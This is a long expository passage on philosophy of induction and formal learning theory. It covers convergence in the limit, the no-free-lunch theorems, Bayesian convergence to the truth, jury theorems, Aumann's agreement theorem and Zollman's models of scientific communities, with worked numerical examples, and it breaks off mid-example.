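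### The account that keeps dipping

Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, gives an example of a similar difficulty that does not depend on the limits of computers. Alice has agreed to keep assets of a certain value in an account as security for Bob, who can check the balance at regular intervals, such as daily. He wants to know whether the balance will eventually stay at or above the agreed value permanently, even if it sometimes falls short first.

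No method can guarantee that Bob will eventually settle on the correct answer. Suppose the account has enough every day until he answers "yes". If his method converges to the truth, he must eventually do so, because the account might never fall short again. Then it falls short every day until he answers "no", as he also must eventually, and then it has enough until he says "yes" again. If this goes on forever, the account falls short infinitely often, so the correct answer is "no", but Bob never settles on it.

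Bob can have a guarantee if he asks a narrower question. Suppose he asks whether Alice's account will fall short at most twice and then have enough for good. He can answer "yes" whenever the account has enough and "no" whenever it doesn't, and switch permanently to "no" if it falls short a third time. He then changes his mind at most five times, or at most $2k+1$ times if he allows for $k$ shortfalls instead of two. If the account falls short once and then recovers for good, Bob will eventually settle on "yes", which is true and implies "yes" to his original question. He still can't tell in advance how many shortfalls to allow for.

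### What makes a question answerable in the end

In the 1960s the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied how languages can be learned. He used the term "identification in the limit" for a learner eventually settling on the right answer, even if she can never announce that she has done so. This is pointwise convergence. A simple case of one of his theorems concerns a language whose words are "ha", "haha", "hahaha" and so on, either up to some longest word or without end. A speaker may repeat words to a child as often as he likes, but the child will eventually hear every word in the language.

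The speaker can prevent the child from learning the language. He says only "ha" until she concludes that it is the only word. She must eventually conclude this, because it might be true. He then adds "haha" until she concludes that this is the longest word, and so on. If he continues forever, the language has no longest word and he eventually says every word in it, but she never stops changing her mind. Learning becomes easy if he also tells her which strings are not words and eventually covers every string. She assumes there is no longest word until he rejects a string, and from then on she concludes that the longest word is one "ha" shorter than the shortest string he has rejected.

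Whether any method can converge to the truth on a question depends on which hypotheses are refutable. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of evidence will eventually contradict it. "All ravens are black" is refutable on the ornithologist's assumptions, but "some raven is not black" isn't, because an endless run of black ravens would make it false without ever contradicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formal learning theory gives the theorem for questions with finitely or countably many possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A method that converges to the truth exists if and only if each answer is equivalent to a finite or countable disjunction ("this, or this, or this…") of refutable hypotheses.

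The entry illustrates it with two claims, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. The inquirer assumes that one of these is true and will observe swans forever. Neither claim is refutable. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. But "all but finitely many are white" is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, or…", and each item on this list is refutable. For example, a fourth black swan refutes "at most three are black".

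She can turn this into a method by putting the refutable hypotheses for both answers in a single list: no black swans, no white swans, at most one black, at most one white, and so on. At each stage she finds the first hypothesis that the evidence hasn't refuted and gives the answer it belongs to. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, that hypothesis is "at most 50 are black", so she answers "white". At least one hypothesis on the list is true. Only finitely many false ones come before the first true one, and the evidence will eventually refute them all. From then on she always gives the right answer.

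The same reasoning works for any question that meets the condition, which proves half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose that some method converges to the truth. Then an answer is true exactly when the method settles on it, meaning that the method gives that answer at every stage from the first on, or from the second on, or from the third on, and so on. Each of these hypotheses is refutable, since a single different answer at a later stage would contradict it. So any answer that a method can reliably reach must break up into refutable hypotheses.

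Methods with this guarantee can disagree for a long time. The encyclopedia describes another such method for the swans, which changes its answer only when more than 70% of the swans so far are of the other colour. Someone using it who currently answers "black" will still answer "black" after 100 white swans and 50 black ones, since only 67% are white. The inquirer with the list answers "white" on the same evidence. The two will eventually agree, but the theorem doesn't establish which of them a third person should believe now.

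In statistics, evidence rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright. For example, a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Genin and Kelly extend the theory to such cases by replacing contradiction with a test whose chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis can be made as small as one likes. By this standard, enough tosses will show that a coin is not exactly fair, but no number will show that it is.

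### When two theories predict the same evidence

Sometimes waiting for more evidence of the kind available doesn't help. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016) describe the simplest case in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*. If two possible states of the world have exactly the same observable properties, no method will ever distinguish them.

The philosopher Clark Glymour found an example of this in the study of the mind. Some neuropsychologists try to identify the mind's parts, or modules, by comparing the abilities of healthy people with those of people with brain damage. If one patient understands spoken words but not written ones, and another the reverse, this suggests that the two abilities depend at least partly on different modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glymour argued in 1994 that for some possible arrangements of modules, we could not work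 out which one is real from any amount of evidence about how people respond to stimuli.

For example, one theory might say that a single module recognises words, and another that two modules do it in sequence and that every task using one of them also uses the other. Damage to either of the two modules would then cause the same loss as damage to the single module. Studying more patients, however many, wouldn't show which theory is right, though a different kind of evidence, such as recordings from inside the brain, might.

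In the same year the philosopher Jeffrey Bub showed that some restrictive assumptions about how modules connect are enough to restore the guarantee of eventually reaching the truth. On those assumptions, a complete set of behavioural observations reveals how a normal mind is arranged. Bub's method represents each theory as a diagram of modules with arrows between them, and compares the routes that each diagram allows. It chooses a theory that fits the evidence, provided that no other theory that fits allows only some of the same routes. Glymour and Bub don't contradict each other, because Bub's assumptions rule out possibilities that Glymour left open. But the behaviour of patients may not give someone who doubts those assumptions a reason to accept them.

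### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to lead to the much more sweeping conclusion that no way of learning from data is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with predictions about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, we predict whether our oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories of tasty and bad bowls, and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three predictions right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

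Once we have chosen a rule, we can work out the history from which mornings the rule gets right and which it gets wrong. There are eight such patterns, one for each history. So if we give the eight histories equal weight, every rule is right half the time on average. A rule that expects tasty oatmeal after two tasty bowls does no better than one that expects the opposite. Wolpert proved similar results for more realistic problems and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this reasoning, choosing the method that did best on test data is no more justified than choosing the one that did worst.

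The weak point is the equal weighting. If all histories are equally probable, after two tasty bowls the third is as likely to be bad as good, and the same would be true after a thousand tasty bowls. Giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that the past provides no evidence about the future, which explains why all learning methods do equally well.

Wolpert replied that other weightings could favour any algorithm over any other, so people who trust a particular algorithm must show that the real weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his weighting too, and hasn't done so. They also see no good reason to think that each way the world might be has an objective probability.

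They accept a weaker claim, which needs no weighting. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is like Putnam's result, and it means that every such algorithm has a bias that suits some situations and not others.

But many of the algorithms that people actually use don't work from data alone. They also need a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Suppose a doctor wants to predict which patients will react badly to a drug and has 1,000 candidate rules. She tries them all on a random sample of patients and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If there are $N$ candidates and $n$ patients, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of the rule she picks will exceed that of the best candidate by no more than

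$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 candidates, 2,120 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to ten percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever causes the reactions, as long as future patients come from the same population as the sample. The doctor can also work out in advance how many patients she needs. She would have had no such guarantee if she had picked the rule that made the most mistakes, so the two ways of choosing are not equivalent.

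Her guarantee only compares the rule she picks with the other candidates. If the best of the 1,000 is wrong about 40% of patients, hers could be wrong about half. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a method can be justified relative to a model (here, the set of 1,000 candidate rules), but that no model has an absolute justification. The doctor's knowledge of medicine may give her good reasons to choose one set of candidates over another, but those reasons don't come from the theorem.

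### Ordinary questions with limits

The proofs by Putnam and Turing concern methods that must handle infinitely many cases, and the case that defeats a method depends on the method. They don't identify any sequence that every method fails to predict, or any program that every checker fails to classify. Any single program is classified correctly either by a checker that always answers "stops" or by one that always answers "runs for ever", though this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which of the two is right.

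Many ordinary questions require only a limited number of checks, as the raven question does if there are only 1,000 ravens. We can answer "Will this program stop within a million steps?" by running the program for at most a million steps. The halting problem arises only because no such limit applies to programs in general.

A question can be limited in scope and still be impossible to answer. If a patient died in 1850 and nobody recorded her symptoms, there may be no evidence left that would tell us whether she had typhoid. This is like Glymour's problem, but his result doesn't show that it arises in her case. To show that, we would have to check whether the surviving evidence would be the same whether or not she had typhoid. Other questions are answerable in principle but take too long. A program could work out whether White can force a win at chess by checking every possible position, but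 there are far too many for any computer to get through.

We also can't work out from the theorems how often careful people are wrong. A panel that has to decide whether a drug harms more than one patient in a hundred doesn't face an opponent who reads its reasoning and then changes how the patients react in order to refute it. The panel may still be wrong because the trial was small, the volunteers were unusually healthy or the members misread the data. How likely it is to be wrong depends on the trial and the panel.

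## Does updating beliefs by Bayes' rule lead to the truth in the end?

A reasoner can state how probable she thinks each answer to a question is, instead of answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". She can then use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as evidence comes in. Many philosophers and statisticians, known as Bayesians, think this is how rational people should learn. On many questions the rule leads to the truth, but only if the reasoner gave the truth enough probability to begin with.

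Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and she thinks these two biases equally likely. The probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence are her prior. She tosses the coin once and it lands heads. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if $H$ is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability she gave the evidence before seeing it. She expected heads with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, so her new probability that the bias is 0.6 is $0.3/0.45$, or two thirds.

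Odds are often easier to work with. Heads is twice as probable with a bias of 0.6 as with 0.3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each tail multiplies them by $0.4/0.7 = 4/7$.

### Two optimistic theorems

Before the toss, she expects no change in her probability on average. It will rise to 2/3 with probability 0.45 and fall to 4/11 with probability 0.55, and the average of these is 1/2, where she started. Her probability is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between two limits, such as 0 and 1, converges to some value with probability one.

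To see why, suppose a ticket pays £1 if the hypothesis is true and always sells at her current probability. If the price swung between 30p and 70p for ever, a trader could keep buying at 30p and selling at 70p. His profits would grow without limit, and he would never risk more than the 30p he paid for his latest ticket. Nobody can expect to profit like that in a fair game, so endless swings have probability zero.

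In 1937 the French mathematician Paul Lévy proved a special case that concerns the truth. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, states it for endless coin tosses. For any claim that the whole infinite sequence of tosses would settle, the reasoner gives probability 1 to her probability for the claim approaching 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The result does not cover claims that the tosses would leave open. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, points out that tosses may reveal a coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

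David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion theorem about agreement in 1962. Suppose two reasoners see the same evidence, and their priors agree about which events have probability zero. Then each is certain that the largest gap between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero as evidence accumulates. This matters to Bayesians because a prior can look arbitrary, and the theorem seems to show that the choice of prior makes little difference in the end.

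The condition is stricter than it sounds. Someone sure that a coin's bias is 0.3 and someone sure that it is 0.6 both think any finite run of heads and tails could happen. But they disagree about which long-run frequencies are possible, and no number of tosses will make them agree.

### Probability one, according to whom?

In Doob's theorem, the probability of success is calculated from the reasoner's own prior. She is certain that she will find the truth, but her certainty is only as reliable as that prior.

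Suppose the ornithologist thinks that every raven has the same unknown chance of being black, and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ black ravens, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next is black, which is 99% after 98 ravens. But her prior gives probability zero to an endless run of black ravens, because such a run requires a chance of exactly 1, which is only one of infinitely many equally likely values. Bayes' rule updates this probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero. If all ravens are black, she will never come to believe it, however many she sees. This is consistent with Doob's theorem, because she fails only in a situation to which she gave probability zero.

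She could do better with another prior. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black", 1/4 to the first non-black raven being raven 1, 1/8 to its being raven 2, and so on. After ten black ravens, her probability that all are black is 1,024/1,025, and it keeps rising towards 1 unless a non-black raven appears, when it drops to 0. This prior leads to the truth in every situation her assumptions allow.

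Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, derive a similar guarantee for hypotheses about chance from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. If the reasoner's prior gives any positive probability, however small, to the hypothesis that governs the data, her predictions will approach the true chances. This happens with probability one according to the true chances, not just according to her own prior. She can therefore rely on the guarantee if she is sure that her prior includes the true hypothesis.

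### The coin that was fair all along

Now suppose the coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by $2 \times 4/7 = 8/7$. If she starts from equal priors and 100 tosses split evenly, the odds become

$$\left(\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.7}\right)^{50} = \left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794$$

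to 1 in favour of 0.6. After 1,000 tosses that split evenly, they are about $10^{29}$ to 1. The tosses need not split exactly evenly, since the odds move towards 0.6 in the long run as long as the share of heads stays above about 44.7%. A fair coin's share of heads approaches 50% with probability one, so she becomes ever more certain of something false.

A second reasoner who starts 99 to 1 in favour of 0.3 will be about 8 to 1 in favour of 0.6 after the same 100 tosses, and more than 6,000 to 1 after 200. The two reasoners began far apart, updated correctly on the same evidence and came to agree on a wrong answer.

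The statistician Robert Berk proved a general theorem about such cases in 1966. When none of the hypotheses is true, belief concentrates, under fairly broad conditions, on whichever is closest to the truth. If the true chances of the outcomes are $p_i$ and a hypothesis gives them chances $q_i$, its distance from the truth in the relevant sense is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For a fair coin, this is about 0.020 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, so the reasoner's belief settles on 0.6. That is the better of the two values if she only wants to predict the next toss. But if she wants to know whether the coin favours heads, the evidence has made her almost certain that it does, even though the coin is fair.

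When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, she may never settle on one. Suppose the coin is fair, but she considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 towards heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is not unusual, and it would put the odds at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of 0.6 or 0.4 respectively. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails forever, so she will be nearly certain of each false hypothesis in turn.

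She could notice that something is wrong by checking how well her favourite hypothesis fits the data. With a bias of 0.6, the chance of 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses is only about 3%, and the chance of 500 or fewer in 1,000 is less than one in a billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on her list with one another, so she needs a separate check like this one to conclude that they are all bad.

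### Including the truth is not always enough

She could have avoided the mistake by considering every possible bias. If she starts by treating all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 50 heads in 100 tosses she will be about 95% sure that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, and more tosses will narrow the range around 0.5. This works even though she gave the exact value 0.5 a prior probability of zero, because she gave every range around it, however narrow, a positive probability.

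The American statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 which priors lead to the truth for any repeated process with a finite number of possible outcomes, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die. As Belot reports the result, a prior does so, with probability one according to the true chances, if and only if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

Freedman also showed that this condition is not sufficient when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as there are for the number of calls an exchange receives in an hour if we set no upper limit. For any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and yet makes the reasoner ever more certain of the false one. This can happen because a hypothesis may count as close to the truth if it gives nearly the right probabilities to common outcomes, even if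 it gives far too little probability to rare ones. Each rare outcome is then strong evidence against it, and a hypothesis that is worse overall but gives rare outcomes more probability can end up more probable.

In 1965 Freedman proved that typical priors, in the topological sense of Belot's two-player game, fail for most hypotheses. Other priors lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is correct, but the reasoner has to choose one of them on purpose. Being open-minded in the ordinary sense doesn't ensure that she will.

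### Must Bayesians be overconfident?

Belot thinks Doob's theorem is an embarrassment to Bayesians. Suppose someone reveals an endless string of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and asks whether it eventually becomes constant. No finite number of bits can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded on such a question if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some further bits would bring her probability for "yes" to at least one half and others would bring it below one half.

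An adversary can make an open-minded reasoner waver forever, much as Alice's account could do to Bob. A reasoner whose prior is not open-minded at some point makes up her mind for good while the string could still go either way, so she is wrong about some of its continuations. Every prior therefore fails on some strings. For open-minded priors, failure is even typical in the sense of the game, because the player who wants failure can push the reasoner's probability above one half and back below it on every turn.

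The reasoner still assigns probability zero to failing. She is as sure of success here as with an ordinary coin, where success really is almost certain. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

She must be certain only that she will succeed in the infinite long run, and she may think it quite likely that she will be wrong after a hundred bits, or a million. But her certainty about the long run has consequences for finite amounts of evidence. In the raven problem, her probabilities for the first non-black raven being number 1, 2, 3 and so on must add up to no more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero. Whatever prior she chooses, there is some number $N$ such that she gives a probability of less than 1% to the first non-black raven turning up after bird $N$. A different prior would have given a different $N$, and she has no observations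 to justify hers when she starts.

This dwindling depends on a rule called countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. The philosopher Adam Elga answered Belot by giving up the rule. Without it, the ornithologist could give probability 1/2 to "some raven is not black" and zero to each particular raven being the first non-black one. Her probability that all ravens are black would then stay at 1/2 however many black ravens she saw. If all ravens are black, she would never get closer to the truth. She can work this out beforehand, so she is no longer certain of success.

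The drawback of this humility is that she is now certain that each particular raven will be black, but thinks there is only an even chance that they all will be. Gong and colleagues, writing in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, also argue that priors like Elga's can be deceptive, meaning that they lead to certainty about a false hypothesis. Admitting that this might happen is more candid than ruling it out, but it doesn't make her method more reliable.

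The philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed that reasoners use a set of probabilities for each claim instead of a single one. Like Elga's proposal, his avoids the charge of arrogance because it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will converge to the truth.

Other replies accept the theorem. According to Huttegger, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argue that topological size has no bearing on probability. Coin tossing gives a good reason to agree. A typical sequence of tosses, in the game's sense, has no long-run frequency of heads, because a player can always add enough heads or tails to move the frequency up or down again. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that a fair coin's frequency will settle near 50%. Belot notes that on any reasonable space with uncountably many points, every prior gives probability zero to some topologically large set, so topological size and probability were bound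 to disagree about which sets are large.

The clash is more common for some questions than for others. *Pride and Probability* identifies several natural classes of problem for which Bayesian convergence is typical even in the topological sense, though every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it isn't typical.

Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) argues that most of the worry disappears if we think about learning from a large but finite number of observations. One way to do this is to stop distinguishing between hypotheses that differ only at infinity. Huttegger later described this approach as explaining the worry away, and tried to accommodate the worry instead.

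His later proposal replaces the endless sequence of tosses with one whose length is an infinitely large number. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s how to calculate rigorously with such numbers. Such a sequence has a last toss, which no ordinary finite number of observations can reach. If the reasoner thinks the coin is fair, her probability that the last toss lands heads will still be 1/2 after any number of tosses she could actually observe. She can therefore expect never to get near the truth about the last toss, though she can still expect to learn the long-run frequency of heads.

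Doob's original theorem remains correct on Huttegger's approach, but he denies that the success it guarantees is always within reach of finite evidence. In the new setting, the reasoner is certain only that she won't noticeably change her mind infinitely often. She expects to approach the truth only if she also thinks that finite evidence will nearly settle the question. A modest person can reasonably believe this, but the judgement still comes from her own prior. Huttegger's framework allows modesty but doesn't require it, and two people can disagree about which questions warrant it.

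Belot's main point is that a reasoner's certainty that she will find the truth is no evidence that she will. That certainty follows from the axioms of probability whatever her prior is, even if she considers only two biases and both are wrong. This argument doesn't need topology.

### Considering every hypothesis a computer could state

One way to reduce the risk of leaving out the truth is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Solomonoff's method of prediction in effect uses a prior that includes every pattern a computer program could produce. In a suitable programming language, a program $L$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, so shorter programs count for more.

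Because this reasoner's hypotheses include the true program, she can go wrong only a limited number of times. If a program of length $L$ produces the bits, her prior probability for any initial stretch of them is at least $2^{-L}$. Each time she gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, the probability of the stretch so far at least halves, so this can happen at most $L$ times. If the program is 1,000 bits long, she makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever.

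She can't tell when she has made the last of them. The limit also depends on the programming language, which she has to choose before she sees the data. A pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language may take a million in another. The bigger problem is that no computer can carry out the method. By Putnam's diagonal argument, a Bayesian who can calculate her predictions always leaves out some computable pattern.

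### Adding hypotheses along the way

A more practical remedy is to start with a few hypotheses and add others as people think of them. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if all the hypotheses proposed so far are false. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into several versions of what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

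Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether such a reasoner is guaranteed to converge to the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. The guarantee holds if people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses. If they never stop, all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions can fail to converge to the truth.

In one version, the reasoner may give a new hypothesis any probability she likes. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and she has already considered this bias. If people keep proposing false hypotheses on which the next toss is sure to be tails, and she gives each new one a probability of 20%, her probability for tails will be at least 20% each time, so it will never settle at the correct 10%.

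In a stricter version, she has to take each new hypothesis's prior from the share she set aside for the catch-all, so later hypotheses get less and less. She then works out how well the new hypothesis fits the evidence so far. But people can tailor hypotheses to evidence they have already seen. Suppose a fair coin has landed in some particular order 20 times, and someone proposes that this exact sequence was inevitable and that the next toss has a 90% chance of being heads. The true hypothesis gave the sequence a probability of about one in a million, and the new one gives it a probability of 1. Even if the prior was 1/2 for the true hypothesis and only 1/1,000 for the new one, the new one is now about 2,000 times as probable. Further tosses will show that it is wrong, but by then someone can propose another, tailored to the longer record. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct an endless series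 of such hypotheses that prevents the reasoner's predictions from ever settling on the truth.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this version by giving a new hypothesis no credit for evidence collected before anyone proposed it. The reasoner treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so the tailored hypothesis stays at 1 in 1,000 until it predicts something new. With this change, once someone proposes the true hypothesis, her probability for the next outcome approaches the true chance, with probability one according to the true chances. An ordinary Bayesian who includes the truth from the start gets a stronger guarantee, which covers all future events and not just the next one. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the stronger guarantee holds for their method too, but they have not proved it.

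The repair also has a drawback. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists counted this in the theory's favour. Under the repaired rule, it would not have counted as support for the theory at all.

The reasoner who believed in a bias of 0.6 can still reach the truth, but with some delay. Suppose that after her first 100 tosses someone suggests that the coin might be fair, and she gives this a probability of 1%. If later tosses also split evenly, the new hypothesis becomes as probable as a bias of 0.6 about 226 tosses after the suggestion, and 1,000 tosses after it the odds are over 7 million to 1 in favour of a fair coin. But someone has to suggest the new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide assume that such suggestions come from outside, and leave open when a reasoner should look for new hypotheses.

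## Is agreement among experts a sign that they are right?

People can agree and all be wrong, like the two reasoners who became sure that a fair coin favoured heads. Most of us still have to rely on other people's agreement. A patient who can't interpret a drug trial can at least find out whether doctors agree about the drug. Their agreement should reassure her less if they would have agreed even when they were wrong.

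### A hundred and one judges

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that seems to justify trusting large groups. Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 55% of the time, and they are right or wrong independently, so knowing that one judge is right tells you nothing about the others. The majority is right if at least 51 judges are, and the probability of that is

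$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{101-k} \approx 0.84$$

Each judge is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but the majority is right about 84% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general result. If the judges are independent, equally competent and right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of judges grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. Weak judges may need a very large panel to reach high reliability. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority's reliability passes 80% with 17 judges who are each right 60% of the time, but judges who are right 51% of the time need a panel of 1,771.

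If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority of 101 judges about a 16% chance of being right, and adding more judges lowers that chance.

Now suppose the judges are not independent but all take their answer from one laboratory report that is right 80% of the time. The majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, so the other 100 judges add nothing. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse a more realistic case, in which jurors share a body of evidence but may misread it. Suppose each judge reads the report correctly 55% of the time, so that most of the 101 judges read it correctly with probability 0.844. The majority is right if the report is right and most judges read it correctly, or if the report is wrong and most misread it, which has a probability of $0.8 \times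 0.844 + 0.2 \times 0.156$, or about 71%. Adding judges would make a majority misreading less likely, but it would not correct mistakes in the report.

| How the judges decide | One judge | 101 judges | Ever more judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 55% | 84% | approaches 100% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 45% | 16% | approaches 0% |
| All repeat a report that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
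| Each reads that report correctly 55% of the time | 53% | 71% | approaches 80% |

### Why secret votes are not independent

When the members of an FDA panel vote simultaneously, their votes can't influence each other, but that doesn't make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Judges who have never met may still have seen the same evidence and learned the same methods, and an overheated courtroom can impair the judgement of everyone in it.

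Dietrich and List suggest imagining that you know a defendant is guilty and then learn that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence they saw was misleading, and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would not change what you expected of the eleventh.

A unanimous vote can be a reason for suspicion. If 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in $10^{26}$. Such a vote is evidence that the judges are far more competent than that, or that something they have in common is producing the same answer.

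When judges share misleading evidence, each is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority, even if the judges' remaining errors are independent. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time in four cases out of five, but only 40% of the time in the fifth, where a lying witness seems honest. Overall, one judge is right 64% of the time and the majority in a group of 101 about 80%. In the cases with the lying witness, however, the majority is right only 2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that the idea of an infallible crowd is untenable.

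Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, doubts that agreement between different procedures deserves special weight. He argues that if procedures only have to be slightly different and independent given the truth, a scientist could keep adding support for a result by repeating one experiment with trivial changes, which is absurd. This is a good argument against simply assuming independence. Ten readings from a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high will agree with each other and all be wrong. But a mercury thermometer and an electronic one are less likely to have the same fault, so their agreement is stronger evidence, and Hudson's argument doesn't show otherwise.

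### Agreeing to disagree

Condorcet's judges vote without exchanging views, but the mathematician Robert Aumann considered people who know each other's opinions. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence is quite different. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

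Suppose two people think all biases of a coin are equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 probability of landing heads, and the one who gets tails thinks it has a 1/3 probability. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had tossed the coin several times without knowing how many tosses the other had made, they might have to announce revised numbers several times before they agreed.

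The proof is short. Let $C$ be the smallest set of situations that is common knowledge between them, in the sense that both know the real situation is in it, know that they both know this, and so on. The first person's evidence divides $C$ into parts. Since her probability for the event $A$ is common knowledge, it must be the same number, $q_1$, in every part. Her average over the whole of $C$ is therefore also $q_1$. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is $q_2$. But they share a prior, so both averages are the prior probability of $A$ given $C$:

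$$q_1 = P(A \mid C) = q_2$$

Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, in which the event happens in situations 1 and 4. Ann knows only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob knows only whether it is 4. If it is 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They can still differ because Bob thinks the situation might be 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know his number. If they announce their numbers, Bob can rule out situation 3 and will also settle on 1/2.

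Experts can agree on a probability and still be far from the truth. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to medicine. Suppose a drug harms people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and a patient has a 50% chance of having each, independently. Alice has tested him for one variant and Bob for the other. Whatever their tests show, each puts the probability that the drug will harm him at 1/2. They agree from the start and would learn nothing by comparing probabilities, but if they compared test results, they would know whether the drug would harm him.

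Frongillo and colleagues also prove that close agreement does lead to accuracy when the experts' information has diminishing returns. This means that Alice's information is worth no more to someone who already has Bob's than to someone who doesn't, whatever part of their evidence has already been revealed. The gene tests don't meet this condition, because each is useless without the other. Two economists who have read mostly the same statistics probably come closer to meeting it. But accuracy here only means being close to what the experts would believe if they pooled all their information. They can still be wrong together if the pooled information is misleading or their common prior leaves out the truth.

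### Giving up too soon

In Aumann's theorem, the evidence is already there and people only have to share it. Scientists also decide what evidence to collect, and their opinions affect that decision. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the consequences in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model adapted from economics. Each simulated scientist chooses between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one, and uses whichever she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with. If everyone comes to think the new treatment is worse, nobody uses it, so no further evidence can show that they were wrong.

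Zollman found that communities in which all scientists saw each other's results reached agreement faster but were more likely to settle on the worse option than communities in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results.

For example, ten doctors know that an old treatment works 50% of the time and that a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, and each doctor starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the 60% rate. In each round, she tries the new treatment on one patient. Each success she hears of multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so she stops using the new treatment when she has heard of two more failures than successes.

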